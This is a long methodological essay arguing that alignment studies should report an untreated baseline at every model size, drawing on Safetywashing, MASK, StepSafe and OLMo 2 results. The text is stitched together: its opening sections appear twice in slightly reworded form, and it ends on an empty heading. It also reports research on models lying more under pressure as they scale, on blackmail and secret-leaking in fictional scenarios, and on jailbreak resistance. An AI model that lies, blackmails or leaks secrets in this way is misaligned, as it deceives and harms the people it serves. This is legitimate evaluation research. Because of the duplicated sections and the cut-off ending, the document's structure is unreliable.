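# Reporting untreated baselines at every model size when testing alignment techniques

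## What an untreated baseline is and what it is meant to show

An untreated baseline is the score a language model gets on a test without the alignment technique that researchers are studying. Researchers subtract this score from the score of a model that received the technique to estimate the technique's effect. A medical trial uses a control group in the same way. Alignment researchers need this comparison because language models keep getting larger and more capable, and more capable models often score better on safety tests even without a safety technique. So when a developer tries a new technique on a new, larger model and the score goes up, nobody can tell from the treated score alone whether the technique or the model's greater capability caused the increase.

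### Models, sizes and techniques

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both.

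All later training is called post-training. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of good answers. Then they use people's preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and reward the language model for answers that the second model rates highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a second model to rate them. The result is an instruction-tuned or "chat" model, the kind the public uses.

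An alignment technique is any change to data, training or prompting meant to make a model behave more as intended. Some of these changes are very easy to make. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. The first technique they tried was to put a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations with an assistant, before the user's text, which left the model's parameters unchanged.

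Model size means the number of parameters, so a "4B" model has four billion. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Askell and colleagues trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each on 400 billion tokens. By this estimate, the smallest took about 3 × 10^19 operations and the largest about 1.2 × 10^23. The largest model had 4,000 times as many parameters as the smallest and took 4,000 times as much compute, because both were trained on the same number of tokens.

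Across model families, size is not a reliable guide to capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) combined each model's results on a dozen general benchmarks into a single capabilities score. Llama-3 8B Instruct scored 1.10, while Falcon 40B Instruct, with five times the parameters, scored 0.54. An untreated model from another family is therefore a poor baseline, even at equal size. A fair comparison needs a treated and an untreated model of the same size and family, tested under the same conditions.

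### The attribution error

The smallest study that can separate a technique's effect from the effect of scale tests a small model and a large one, each with and without the technique. The numbers here come from *StepSafe* (2026), a paper on training language models to judge safety. *StepSafe* trained two Qwen3 models with the same data and settings. The score is a summary measure, and higher is better.

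| | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 28.5 | 35.9 |
| Treated | 53.0 | 54.4 |

Each column shows the technique's effect at one model size, which was 24.5 points at 4B and 18.5 at 8B. The top row shows the effect of scale without the technique, where doubling the model's size gave a 7.4-point improvement.

If the researchers had published only two of the four scores, those of the small untreated model and the large treated one, most readers would attribute the whole 25.9-point difference to the technique. But the technique added 18.5 points at 8B. The untreated 8B model already scored 7.4 points higher than the small untreated model, so comparing only the two published scores would overstate the technique's effect by two fifths.

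In this example the mistake is not serious, since the technique accounts for most of the difference. But a reader can't tell that without the untreated 8B model's score. If that score had been 52 instead of 35.9, the published difference would still have been 25.9 points, but the technique would have accounted for only 2.4 of them.

Differences in model size can also hide the effect of a technique that works. Some safety properties get worse as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues found this for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer. For example, a small untreated model might score 60 on a sycophancy test where higher is better, a large untreated one 45, and the large one 60 after treatment. Comparing only the small untreated model with the large treated one would show no improvement, although the technique raised the large model's score by 15 points.

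A company can publish a misleading comparison without being dishonest. When it releases a successor to its last model, it has normally changed the size, the data and the safety training together, and the obvious thing to publish is the new model's score next to the old one's. That comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the safety training.

The choice of measure can make comparisons between models more misleading. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score also depends on accuracy. That may do little harm when comparing two calibration methods on the same model. Across models of different capability, though, the score mostly ranks them by accuracy, so a larger model will look better calibrated whether or not it is.

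### Why one baseline at one size is not enough

A single untreated run can be very informative. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, includes one in its test of midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 documents, roughly 340 million tokens, about AI systems that choose the aligned action, and another on as many documents about AI systems that choose the misaligned one. The third, the untreated baseline, skipped midtraining. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, which contained no safety training.

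On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the scores were in the expected order, with the untreated model in the middle. On a wider set of chat tests, the two document-trained models mostly scored about the same. Both matched or beat the untreated model on every chat test, on two of them by a substantial margin, so the documents may have had an effect that comparing only the two document-trained models would miss. OpenAI tentatively suggests that either kind of document about alignment may make the subject more salient to the model.

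An untreated baseline also helps separate the effect of the documents from that of the ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores on all but one of the chat tests rose during that training, and anyone comparing only the treated model before and after would have attributed the rise to the documents.

All of this is at one size, however, and a test at one size cannot show a trend. The same post notes that earlier work on the technique had not investigated how it scales to frontier models. An effect of 10 points at 7B is equally consistent with an effect that grows, fades, or becomes harmful on larger models. Each of these has happened in practice. Askell and colleagues found that the benefit of their prompt grew with model size. In *StepSafe*, the gain was 24.5 points on the 4B model and 18.5 on the 8B one, so a researcher who tested only the 4B model and assumed the same gain at 8B would have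 overestimated it by 6 points.

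## What an untreated baseline is and what it is meant to show

An untreated baseline is the score that a language model gets on a test without the alignment technique that researchers are studying. Researchers estimate the technique's effect by comparing this score with that of a model that received the technique, much as a medical trial compares treated patients with a control group. Alignment research needs this comparison because language models keep getting larger and more capable, and a more capable model often scores better on a safety test even without a safety technique. If a developer tries a new technique on a new, larger model and the score goes up, nobody can tell from the treated score alone whether the technique or the model's greater capability raised it.

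### Models, sizes and techniques

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. They adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to improve the predictions. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both.

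All later training is called post-training. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on examples of good answers. Then they use people's preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and reward the language model for answers that the second model rates highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they skip the second model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The result is an instruction-tuned or "chat" model, the kind the public uses.

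An alignment technique is any change to data, training or prompting meant to make a model behave more as intended. Some techniques take very little effort. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They began by leaving the model's parameters unchanged and adding a prompt before the user's text, made up of 14 invented conversations with an assistant and about 4,600 words long.

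Model size is the number of parameters, so a "4B" model has four billion. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Askell and colleagues trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each on 400 billion tokens. The smallest therefore took about 3 × 10^19 operations and the largest about 1.2 × 10^23. Because every model was trained on the same number of tokens, compute and size both increased by a factor of 4,000.

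The correspondence between size and capability does not hold across model families. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, reduced each model's results on a dozen general benchmarks to a single capabilities score. Llama-3 8B Instruct got 1.10, while Falcon 40B Instruct, with five times the parameters, got 0.54. An untreated model from another family is therefore a poor baseline even at equal size. A fair comparison needs a treated and an untreated model of the same size and family, tested under the same conditions.

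### The attribution error

The smallest study that can separate the effect of a technique from the effect of model size tests a small model and a large one, each with and without the technique. The numbers here come from *StepSafe* (2026), a paper on training language models to judge safety. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models with the same data and settings. The score is a summary measure, and higher is better.

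| | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 28.5 | 35.9 |
| Treated | 53.0 | 54.4 |

Each column shows the technique's effect at one model size, which was 24.5 points at 4B and 18.5 at 8B. The top row shows the effect of scale without the technique, where doubling the model's size improved the result by 7.4 points.

Suppose the researchers had published only two of the four numbers, the scores of the small untreated model and the large treated one. The difference is 25.9 points. The technique added 18.5 of those points at 8B, and the other 7.4 are the larger model's lead over the smaller one when neither is treated. Most readers would attribute all 25.9 points to the technique and overstate its effect by two fifths.

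In this example the mistake is tolerable because the technique accounts for most of the published difference. But a reader who sees only the two numbers can't know that. If the untreated 8B model had scored 52 instead of 35.9, the published difference would still have been 25.9 points, but the technique would have contributed only 2.4 of them.

Differences in model size can also hide the effect of a technique that works. Some safety properties get worse as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues found this for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer. Suppose a small untreated model scores 60 on a test where higher scores mean less sycophancy, and a large model scores 45 untreated and 60 after treatment. Comparing the small untreated model with the large treated one would show no improvement, although the technique raised the large model's score by 15 points.

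A company can publish a misleading comparison without being dishonest. When it releases a successor to its last model, it has often changed the size, the data and the safety training together, and it naturally reports the new model's score next to the old one's. The difference between those scores doesn't show how much the safety training contributed.

The choice of measure can make things worse. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, a common measure of calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) that also reflects accuracy. This may do little harm when comparing two calibration methods on the same model. But when models differ in capability, the Brier score mostly ranks them by accuracy, so a larger model can look better calibrated just because it is right more often.

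### Why one baseline at one size is not enough

Researchers can learn a lot from even a single untreated run. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compared three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. In that stage, the researchers trained one version on 230,000 documents, roughly 340 million tokens, about AI systems that choose the aligned action. They trained another on the same number of documents about AI systems that choose the misaligned action. The third version, the untreated baseline, skipped midtraining. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

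On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the scores fell in the expected order, with the untreated model in the middle. On a wider set of chat tests, the two document-trained models mostly scored about the same. Both also matched or beat the untreated model on every chat test, on two of them by a substantial margin, which suggests the documents may have had an effect that comparing only the two document-trained models would miss. OpenAI tentatively suggests that documents about alignment of either kind may make the subject more salient to the model. Scores on all but one of the chat tests also rose during ordinary reinforcement learning, and someone comparing only the treated model before and after would have attributed that rise to the documents.

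All of this concerns one model size, however, and a test at one size can't show how an effect changes with scale. A 10-point effect at 7B is equally consistent with an effect that grows, fades or becomes harmful in larger models. According to the same post, earlier work on the technique had not covered how it scales to frontier models.

Askell and colleagues found that the effect of their prompt grew with model size. In the four cells above, the effect shrinks instead. A researcher who had tested only the 4B model would have expected an effect of 24.5 points at 8B as well, which is six points too high. This change in a technique's effect from one size to another is called the size interaction. The six-point difference is probably more than noise. *StepSafe* reports a standard deviation of 0.8 in the treated score when the 4B training was repeated three times, but gives no such figure for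 the 8B model.

A baseline at every size also shows which of the two scores changed. In the four-cell table, the treated score hardly changed between 4B and 8B, and the gap narrowed because the untreated model improved. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which the untreated models hardly changed with size and the treated ones did. The researchers measured how far language models fall short of professional writers in the uncertainty of their prose, using base and instruction-tuned models at two or three sizes in each of three families, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Gemma 3. Instruction tuning widened the shortfall, but less in larger models. Between the smallest and largest size, the ratio on the main measure changed by at most 0.13 for the base models and by 0.26 to 0.82 for the instruction-tuned ones.

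These two shrinking effects call for different responses. If the effect shrinks because untreated models catch up, a developer may eventually be able to drop the technique. Researchers would instead need to study how the treatment acts on models of different sizes if the untreated models stay the same and the treated ones change. A single baseline at one size would not show which of these is happening.

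### The proposed standard and where it comes from

The proposal is that, for every model size at which researchers report a treated score, they also report the score of an untreated model of the same size and family, on the same test and under the same conditions. If the technique involves extra training, the better comparison is with a baseline-trained model, which gets the same amount of training on ordinary or neutral data, because additional training can shift scores whatever it contains. OpenAI's third version, which skipped the 340 million tokens, was untreated but not baseline-trained. A study of one size needs one baseline and should limit its claim to that size.

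The argument for reporting untreated baselines at every model size draws on several works, none of which states it in full, and it is not an adopted rule. The practice is older than the argument. Askell and colleagues were already plotting scores against model size, with and without their prompt, in 2021.

Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. Among the possible defences, they mention a norm to "simply hold a model constant when evaluating safety methods", but they write that such norms have been weak because later researchers ignore them. They describe how work on robustness to corrupted images drifted away from measures that had controlled for capability. They would prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design. Their three recommendations concern the choice and reporting of benchmarks and the claims that developers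 make, and do not include untreated baselines at each model size.

Some work still follows the norm. In August 2026, Anthropic described automated researchers, built on its model Claude Opus 4.8, that search for fixes to alignment failures. They train a fixed target model and are not allowed to copy behaviour into it from a stronger one. Without that restriction, a small model could gain capability by imitating a larger one, even though its parameter count stayed the same.

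Holding the model constant shows a technique's effect at one model size. In the NeurIPS version of *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues also look across sizes, proposing to judge a new safety method partly by how much it makes a safety property improve with scale. This requires knowing how the property changes with scale without the method. Their own analysis separates base models from chat models, but only as two broad classes drawn from many families, so it does not isolate any one technique.

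De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) make a more direct request in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of open models at matched sizes and found that the effect of tuning could change direction with size. They ask researchers to report "size-conditioned robustness" instead of a single failure rate, and to measure small tuned models directly against their base versions. Their request covers one property, factual sycophancy, and one kind of treatment, the developer's whole post-training.

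Canale (2026), an independent author, adds a demand for consistency across model sizes in the preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*. He defines the burden of an alignment method as the effort needed to bring a model from a stated starting point, such as the pretrained model, to a fixed safety target. His pilot study used one training recipe at every size from 0.5B to 72B, whereas most of the studies he surveyed cover two to five sizes or mix model families. Canale measures effort, while the proposal here concerns differences in score, but both require a known untreated state at each size.

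Other proposals for better reporting leave out the question. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) contains a six-row template for papers that claim a model is aligned. In the row for evidence about the model itself, researchers enter the training method, the tests and the headline scores. They could fill in that row completely and honestly by reporting only the lower right-hand cell of the table.

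## How closely safety scores follow general capability

Developers need a separate untreated baseline at each model size only where untreated safety scores change with size or capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues measured how strongly scores on a wide range of safety benchmarks follow general capability. About half of the benchmarks followed it closely, others hardly followed it, and some moved in the opposite direction.

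### How the capabilities score works

Ren and colleagues started with 27 base models and 26 chat models, from families such as Llama, Qwen, Falcon and Mixtral, and analysed the two groups separately. Nearly every chat model has its base version, or a close relative, among the base models.

For each group they made a table with a row for every model and a column for each of twelve general benchmarks, which cover exam knowledge, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and similar skills. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others. Then they applied principal component analysis, a method for finding the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most. That weighted sum is the capabilities score:

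capabilities score of model i = Σ_j w_j × B_ij

Here B_ij is model i's rescaled result on benchmark j, and w_j is the weight of benchmark j.

This one number accounts for 78.3% of the variance in the twelve results among base models and 70.8% among chat models, so a model that does well on one general benchmark tends to do well on the rest. A score of 0 is the average of the group. Among chat models, scores range from −7.56 for the 0.5B Qwen-1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Among base models, the scores have a 96.5% correlation with training compute.

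Next, Ren and colleagues arranged every safety score so that higher means safer, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. This correlation depends only on how the two scores rank the models. It is 100% if the rankings are the same and −100% if they are exactly reversed. (Most papers would write 78.7% as 0.787.) They also calculated each safety score's correlation with training compute for the 21 chat models whose compute they could find or estimate.

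To decide what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues looked at tests that people already agree measure similar things. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. Among chat models, the general benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40% low.

### Which scores rise with capability and which fall

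The table gives the main results in percent. Each row shows a correlation with the capabilities score, except the calibration row, which shows the correlation with accuracy on the same questions.

| Benchmark | Capability, base models | Capability, chat models | Compute, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 70.3 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 69.7 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| MT-Bench | 64.2 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
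| RMS calibration error | 2.5 | 20.1 | – |
| Jailbreaks, human-written | −79.2 | −31.4 | −15.2 |
| Jailbreaks, model-written (TAP) | −78.7 | −42.8 | −22.5 |
| Jailbreaks, computed suffix (GCG) | −61.5 | −28.4 | −9.2 |
| Sycophancy | −65.6 | −66.8 | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | −92.5 | −87.5 | −91.1 |
| WMDP, chemical security | −90.8 | −81.1 | −83.0 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | −88.4 | −86.0 | −85.7 |

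Scores on ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench follow capability about as closely as scores on general benchmarks do. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises everyday moral norms. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and MT-Bench has 80 conversation questions, with a language model grading the answers as a human user might. Among chat models, MMLU, a large set of exam questions and one of the twelve benchmarks that make up the capabilities score, correlates with that score at 83.2%. The correlation for ETHICS is only one point lower. On MT-Bench, some of the best base models did better than many chat models, so a large enough difference in capability can outweigh the entire effect of post-training.

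Jailbreaks are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Ren and colleagues tried 1,405 templates written by people, attacks refined by another language model, and character strings found by a search algorithm. Among chat models, resistance to all three falls slightly as capability rises. Scores on ANLI, an older robustness test made up of reasoning questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong, have a correlation of +81.5% with capability. Both kinds of test are called adversarial robustness, so a developer who reported only ANLI could present a larger model as more robust.

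WMDP measures knowledge useful for building biological or chemical weapons or for attacking computers, and a model scores higher when it knows less. A negative correlation with general capability is therefore nearly inevitable, since a model that knows more chemistry will usually know more dangerous chemistry. The correlation still matters for testing techniques, because a new model's greater knowledge can hide the effect of a technique that removes some of it.

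Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may follow capability, while scores on tests of behaviour, such as sycophancy, may not. But they warn against relying on this distinction instead of measuring, because plausible arguments about which benchmarks would follow capability were poor predictors of their results.

### How a calibration score can measure accuracy

Calibration is the clearest case of a safety measure that mixes in something else. Suppose a model states a confidence c with each answer, and let p(c) be the share of its answers at that confidence that are right. A perfectly calibrated model has p(c) = c at every level. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. It splits into two parts, with E standing for the average over all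 answers:

Brier score = E[(p(c) − c)²] + E[p(c) × (1 − p(c))]

The left-hand part is the squared calibration error, and its square root is the root mean squared (RMS) calibration error. The right-hand part, the refinement term, depends on how often the model is right. At 50% accuracy it is 0.25, and at 90% it is 0.09. (The split is exact when the score covers only the answer that the model chose. The full formula in *Safetywashing* averages over all the answer options.)

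A small model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. A large model that states 99% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time is overconfident by nine points, but its Brier score is much better, at 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10. The RMS calibration errors, 0 and 9 points, correctly rank the small model as better calibrated.

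Real models show the same pattern. Among chat models answering MMLU questions, the Brier score correlates with accuracy at 95.5% and the RMS calibration error at 20.1%. For image classifiers, the figures are 98.5% and 15.2%. RMS calibration error correlates more strongly with accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Its correlation among chat models there is 47.9%, above the 40% that Ren and colleagues use as their limit for a low correlation.

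An untreated baseline only partly solves this problem. If a technique makes a model more accurate, the model's Brier score can improve over its matched baseline even if its calibration hasn't changed. Researchers therefore also need a suitable measure, and Ren and colleagues have more confidence in redesigning the measure than in norms about baselines.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the correlation with capability also depends on the measure in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. The benchmark's headline score, F1, depends on how many of the unsafe records the model catches and how many of its "unsafe" verdicts are correct. Across 20 models, F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76. Specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly calls safe, correlated at only 0.16, although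 both scores come from the same answers. Another weakness of F1 is that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that produced usable answers.

### Base models against chat models

Base models have had no post-training, so their results are the closest *Safetywashing* comes to an untreated series. Ren and colleagues write that their analysis generally does not change much when they use base models. That holds for sycophancy and WMDP but not for jailbreaks, where the correlation with capability for human-written attacks is −79.2% in base models and −31.4% in chat models. For plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, it is −65.5% in base models and −18.2% in chat models. Their conclusion that resistance to such attacks has little to do with capability therefore describes chat models.

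One probable reason is the scoring method. The score is the share of attacks that fail, and an attack on a weak base model can fail because the model writes something useless. A stronger base model is more able to write what the attacker wanted. Post-training then adds refusals, and how well a model refuses depends a lot on its developer. If this is right, a refusal technique whose treated score stays level across sizes may have a growing effect, because the untreated score falls as models grow. With only the treated scores, the technique would appear to have stopped improving.

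Some of the differences between the columns may be due to chance. A correlation of −31% across 26 models has a 95% interval of roughly −63% to +9%, by a standard approximation that treats the models as independent. By the same approximation, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between base and chat models on human-written jailbreaks, but it could explain the difference on TruthfulQA (69.7% against 81.2%).

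For TruthfulQA, Ren and colleagues also compare how steeply accuracy rises with the capabilities score. The slope is 30.8 for base models and 38.2 for chat models. These can't be percentage points per unit of capabilities score, because the chat models span more than 12 units and accuracy can't rise by more than 100 points. The slopes can still be compared with each other, and the chat slope is about a quarter higher. This comparison is rough, because the two groups' capabilities scores come from separate analyses and a unit may not mean the same in both. If the difference is real, the advantage of chat models over base models on TruthfulQA grows with capability, and a developer who measured the benefit of post-training on small models would underestimate it for large ones.

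RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. Its correlation with accuracy was low in both groups (2.5% and 20.1%), but these correlations alone do not show that the chat models were worse calibrated.

### Why a correlation is not the effect of scale

Falcon 40B and Llama-3 8B differ in training data, design, release date and safety training as well as in size, and a correlation across such models reflects all of these differences. More capable models also tend to be newer, and developers may have put more safety work into them, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. A researcher could also lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by picking models that have had a lot of safety training.

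One of the paper's researchers responded to this objection by agreeing that the correlations depend on the choice of models and benchmarks and do not show causation. The researcher defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will remain as models scale, and added that the method makes most sense within a single class of models, or even a single family. The paper recommends that developers regularly reassess a benchmark's link with capability as new training techniques come in.

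I think the base-model results answer part of the objection.

TruthfulQA scores have a 69.7% correlation with general capability among models that received no later safety training, so such training cannot explain that correlation. It could still explain some of the higher correlation among chat models.

A Spearman correlation also ignores how much the scores change. If ten models of rising capability scored 50.1, 50.2 and so on up to 51.0, the correlation would be 100%, even though the gains would be too small for a developer to advertise. Ren and colleagues therefore also consider the slope, and regard a benchmark as open to safetywashing when the correlation and slope are both high. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that tests for power-seeking and harmful behaviour, the slope was low because scores hardly changed from model to model.

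Readers of the paper have questioned whether the slope adds much. For a straight line fitted to the data,

slope = r × s_y / s_x

where r is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, s_y is the spread of the safety scores and s_x is the spread of the capabilities scores. For a fixed set of models, s_x is the same for every benchmark. Once a reader knows the correlation, the slope adds only the spread of the safety scores, and it would be clearer to report that spread directly. The alternative is to report the slope alone, since a benchmark is open to misuse when its score rises a lot with capability.

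The slope is more useful than the correlation for correcting the attribution error, provided that it comes from untreated models of one family. For the two untreated Qwen3 models in *StepSafe*, the slope is 7.4 points for a doubling from 4B to 8B. A developer can subtract those 7.4 points from a published gain, which isn't possible with a correlation.

### Accuracy and honesty in the MASK benchmark

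Developers have often cited TruthfulQA and similar tests as evidence of honesty, although a model can do well on them just by knowing more. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty and accuracy separately. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. For most of their 1,500 examples, they first give the model a prompt that creates a reason to state something false about a fact, then ask about the same fact neutrally at least three times. They count the statement as a lie if it contradicts the belief. Accuracy is how often the belief is true, and the honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies.

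Across 27 models from five families, training compute correlated with accuracy at 87.3% and with the honesty score at −59.9%, so models trained with more compute tended to know more but also to lie more.

Part of the negative correlation comes from the scoring. Small models often have no consistent belief about a fact, and a model without a belief cannot lie by this definition. When Ren, Agarwal and colleagues excluded those cases, the correlation weakened but did not disappear. They then found no correlation on a stricter version, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts.

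The full results also allow a comparison within one model family, which avoids many of the differences between developers. The table shows the percentages for the Qwen2.5 chat models. The last column is the remainder, made up of evasions, refusals and missing beliefs.

| Model size | Accuracy | Lies | Honest | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 68.7 |
| 1.5B | 28.8 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 47.4 |
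| 3B | 46.8 | 33.8 | 30.7 | 35.5 |
| 7B | 51.6 | 39.0 | 28.9 | 32.1 |
| 14B | 64.4 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| 32B | 63.7 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 27.4 |
| 72B | 66.0 | 49.2 | 23.2 | 27.6 |

Lies more than double between 0.5B and 3B, but explicitly honest answers nearly double too, mostly because the model more often has a belief and takes a clear position. Above 3B, lies keep rising while honest answers fall. Among answers that are either clear lies or clearly honest, lies make up 49% at 0.5B, 52% at 3B and 68% at 72B. The fall in honesty is therefore partly a product of the scoring at small sizes, but looks more genuine at larger ones.

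Other families follow a different pattern. In Llama 3.1, the share of lies rises from 23.5% at 8B to 43.5% at 70B, then falls to 28.0% at 405B. In Qwen1.5, it rises from 35.1% at 7B to 47.8% at 72B, then falls to 35.6% at 110B. These are all chat models, and without scores for their base versions, nobody can tell whether the 405B model lies less often than the 70B model because of its size or its post-training.

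Ren, Agarwal and colleagues also tested two techniques on Llama-2 chat models at 7B and 13B, using the unmodified model's score at each size as the baseline. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2 points at 7B and 8.8 at 13B. The second technique trained small add-on weights to shift the model's internal activity towards the patterns it shows when prompted to be honest, and raised the score by 6.6 points at 7B and 13.1 at 13B. A developer who tested only the 7B model would choose the instruction, even though the extra training gained more at 13B.

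Honesty scores can also change a great deal at a fixed model size. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it writes, on Llama-3.3-70B. The best of three methods raised the MASK honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%. The untreated score comes from the same model, so a larger model's greater capability cannot explain the gain.

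### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, so its figures may not hold for newer models. A benchmark's relation to capability can even reverse. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues point out that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated more misconceptions, but still larger ones later did better.

Newer studies of how models behave have mostly found weak or unstable links with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how readily models acting as agents turn to dangerous capabilities, in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. Safety on this test had a correlation of only about 0.10 with general capability, as measured by ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had treated the same ranking, then called LMSYS Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark and found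 a 62.1% correlation with capability.

Wang and colleagues combined results on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, into a measure of capability and compared it with how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. On 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the correlation was −0.44, so more capable models tended to behave worse. When they extended the test to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, and among the 19 added models alone it was +0.07. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation rose from +0.08 to +0.34 as they added models. The uncertainty is large enough that both changes could be due to chance.

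Wang and colleagues then looked within each of the six developers that had at least four models in the set. Some developers' more capable models were safer and others' were less safe. The average correlation was close to zero for blackmail and leaking (−0.14) and weakly positive for jailbreaks (+0.26). A correlation across developers therefore can't be relied on to predict what will happen when one developer trains a larger model. Correlations from small sets of models can also be unreliable. The correlation between MMLU and R-Judge specificity was 0.85 on the first nine models but 0.16 on 20. Wang and colleagues describe all their analyses as exploratory, and they ran each model only once on each benchmark.

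*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows how differences between groups can produce a strong overall correlation. It tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU correlated at −0.47 with attack success and at +0.84 with a measure of cultural sensitivity. The study then removed each model's average and each language's average to test whether a model is safer in the languages where it is unusually capable. The correlations shrank to −0.03 and +0.23. The original correlations were therefore a poor guide to how these measures relate within one model. The smaller correlations do not show that more capable models are no safer, because the adjustment removes the differences between models.

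These later studies measure capability differently, so their figures do not directly update the 2024 ones. The models that Ren, Agarwal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested had also already been through post-training, so their work has no newer equivalent of the base-model column in *Safetywashing*. With commercial models, the treatment may even be outside the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got a perfect safety score of 1.00 because moderation software blocked the prompts before they reached the models. The best score that came from a model's own behaviour was 0.89, for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

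## Which model counts as the untreated counterpart

Developers save copies of a chat model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training. Any of these earlier checkpoints could serve as the untreated counterpart, and the technique effect depends on which one a researcher picks. OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released checkpoints from each main training stage at 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B.

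Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, describe the stages. They pretrained a base model at each size, then gave it supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO. They finished with reinforcement learning in which a program checks answers, for example to mathematics problems, and rewards the correct ones. The final model has the label Instruct. Each stage starts from the checkpoint that the previous stage produced, so the effect of post-training on any score splits into three parts:

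Instruct − base = (SFT − base) + (DPO − SFT) + (Instruct − DPO)

A developer who wants to measure the effect of post-training as a whole needs the difference between the final model's score and the base model's. A researcher with a new preference method needs a difference like DPO − SFT, because subtracting the base score would also credit the method with the effect of SFT.

On a set of safety tests, the Instruct models averaged 87.6 at 1B, 93.3 at 7B, 89.7 at 13B and 85.9 at 32B. These final scores alone don't show whether the decline above 7B started in pretraining or in a later stage, but anyone can test the earlier checkpoints to look for where it started.

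Even OLMo 2 isn't perfectly matched across sizes. The 7B and 13B models used the same 939,104 SFT prompts, but the 1B and 32B models used a revised set of 866,138, with fewer mentions of a knowledge cutoff date and more carefully checked mathematics answers. A change in the SFT effect between 13B and 32B could therefore come from the data. The base models also trained on different amounts of text, from about 4 trillion tokens at 7B to 6.6 trillion at 32B.

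### The base model, with or without a prompt

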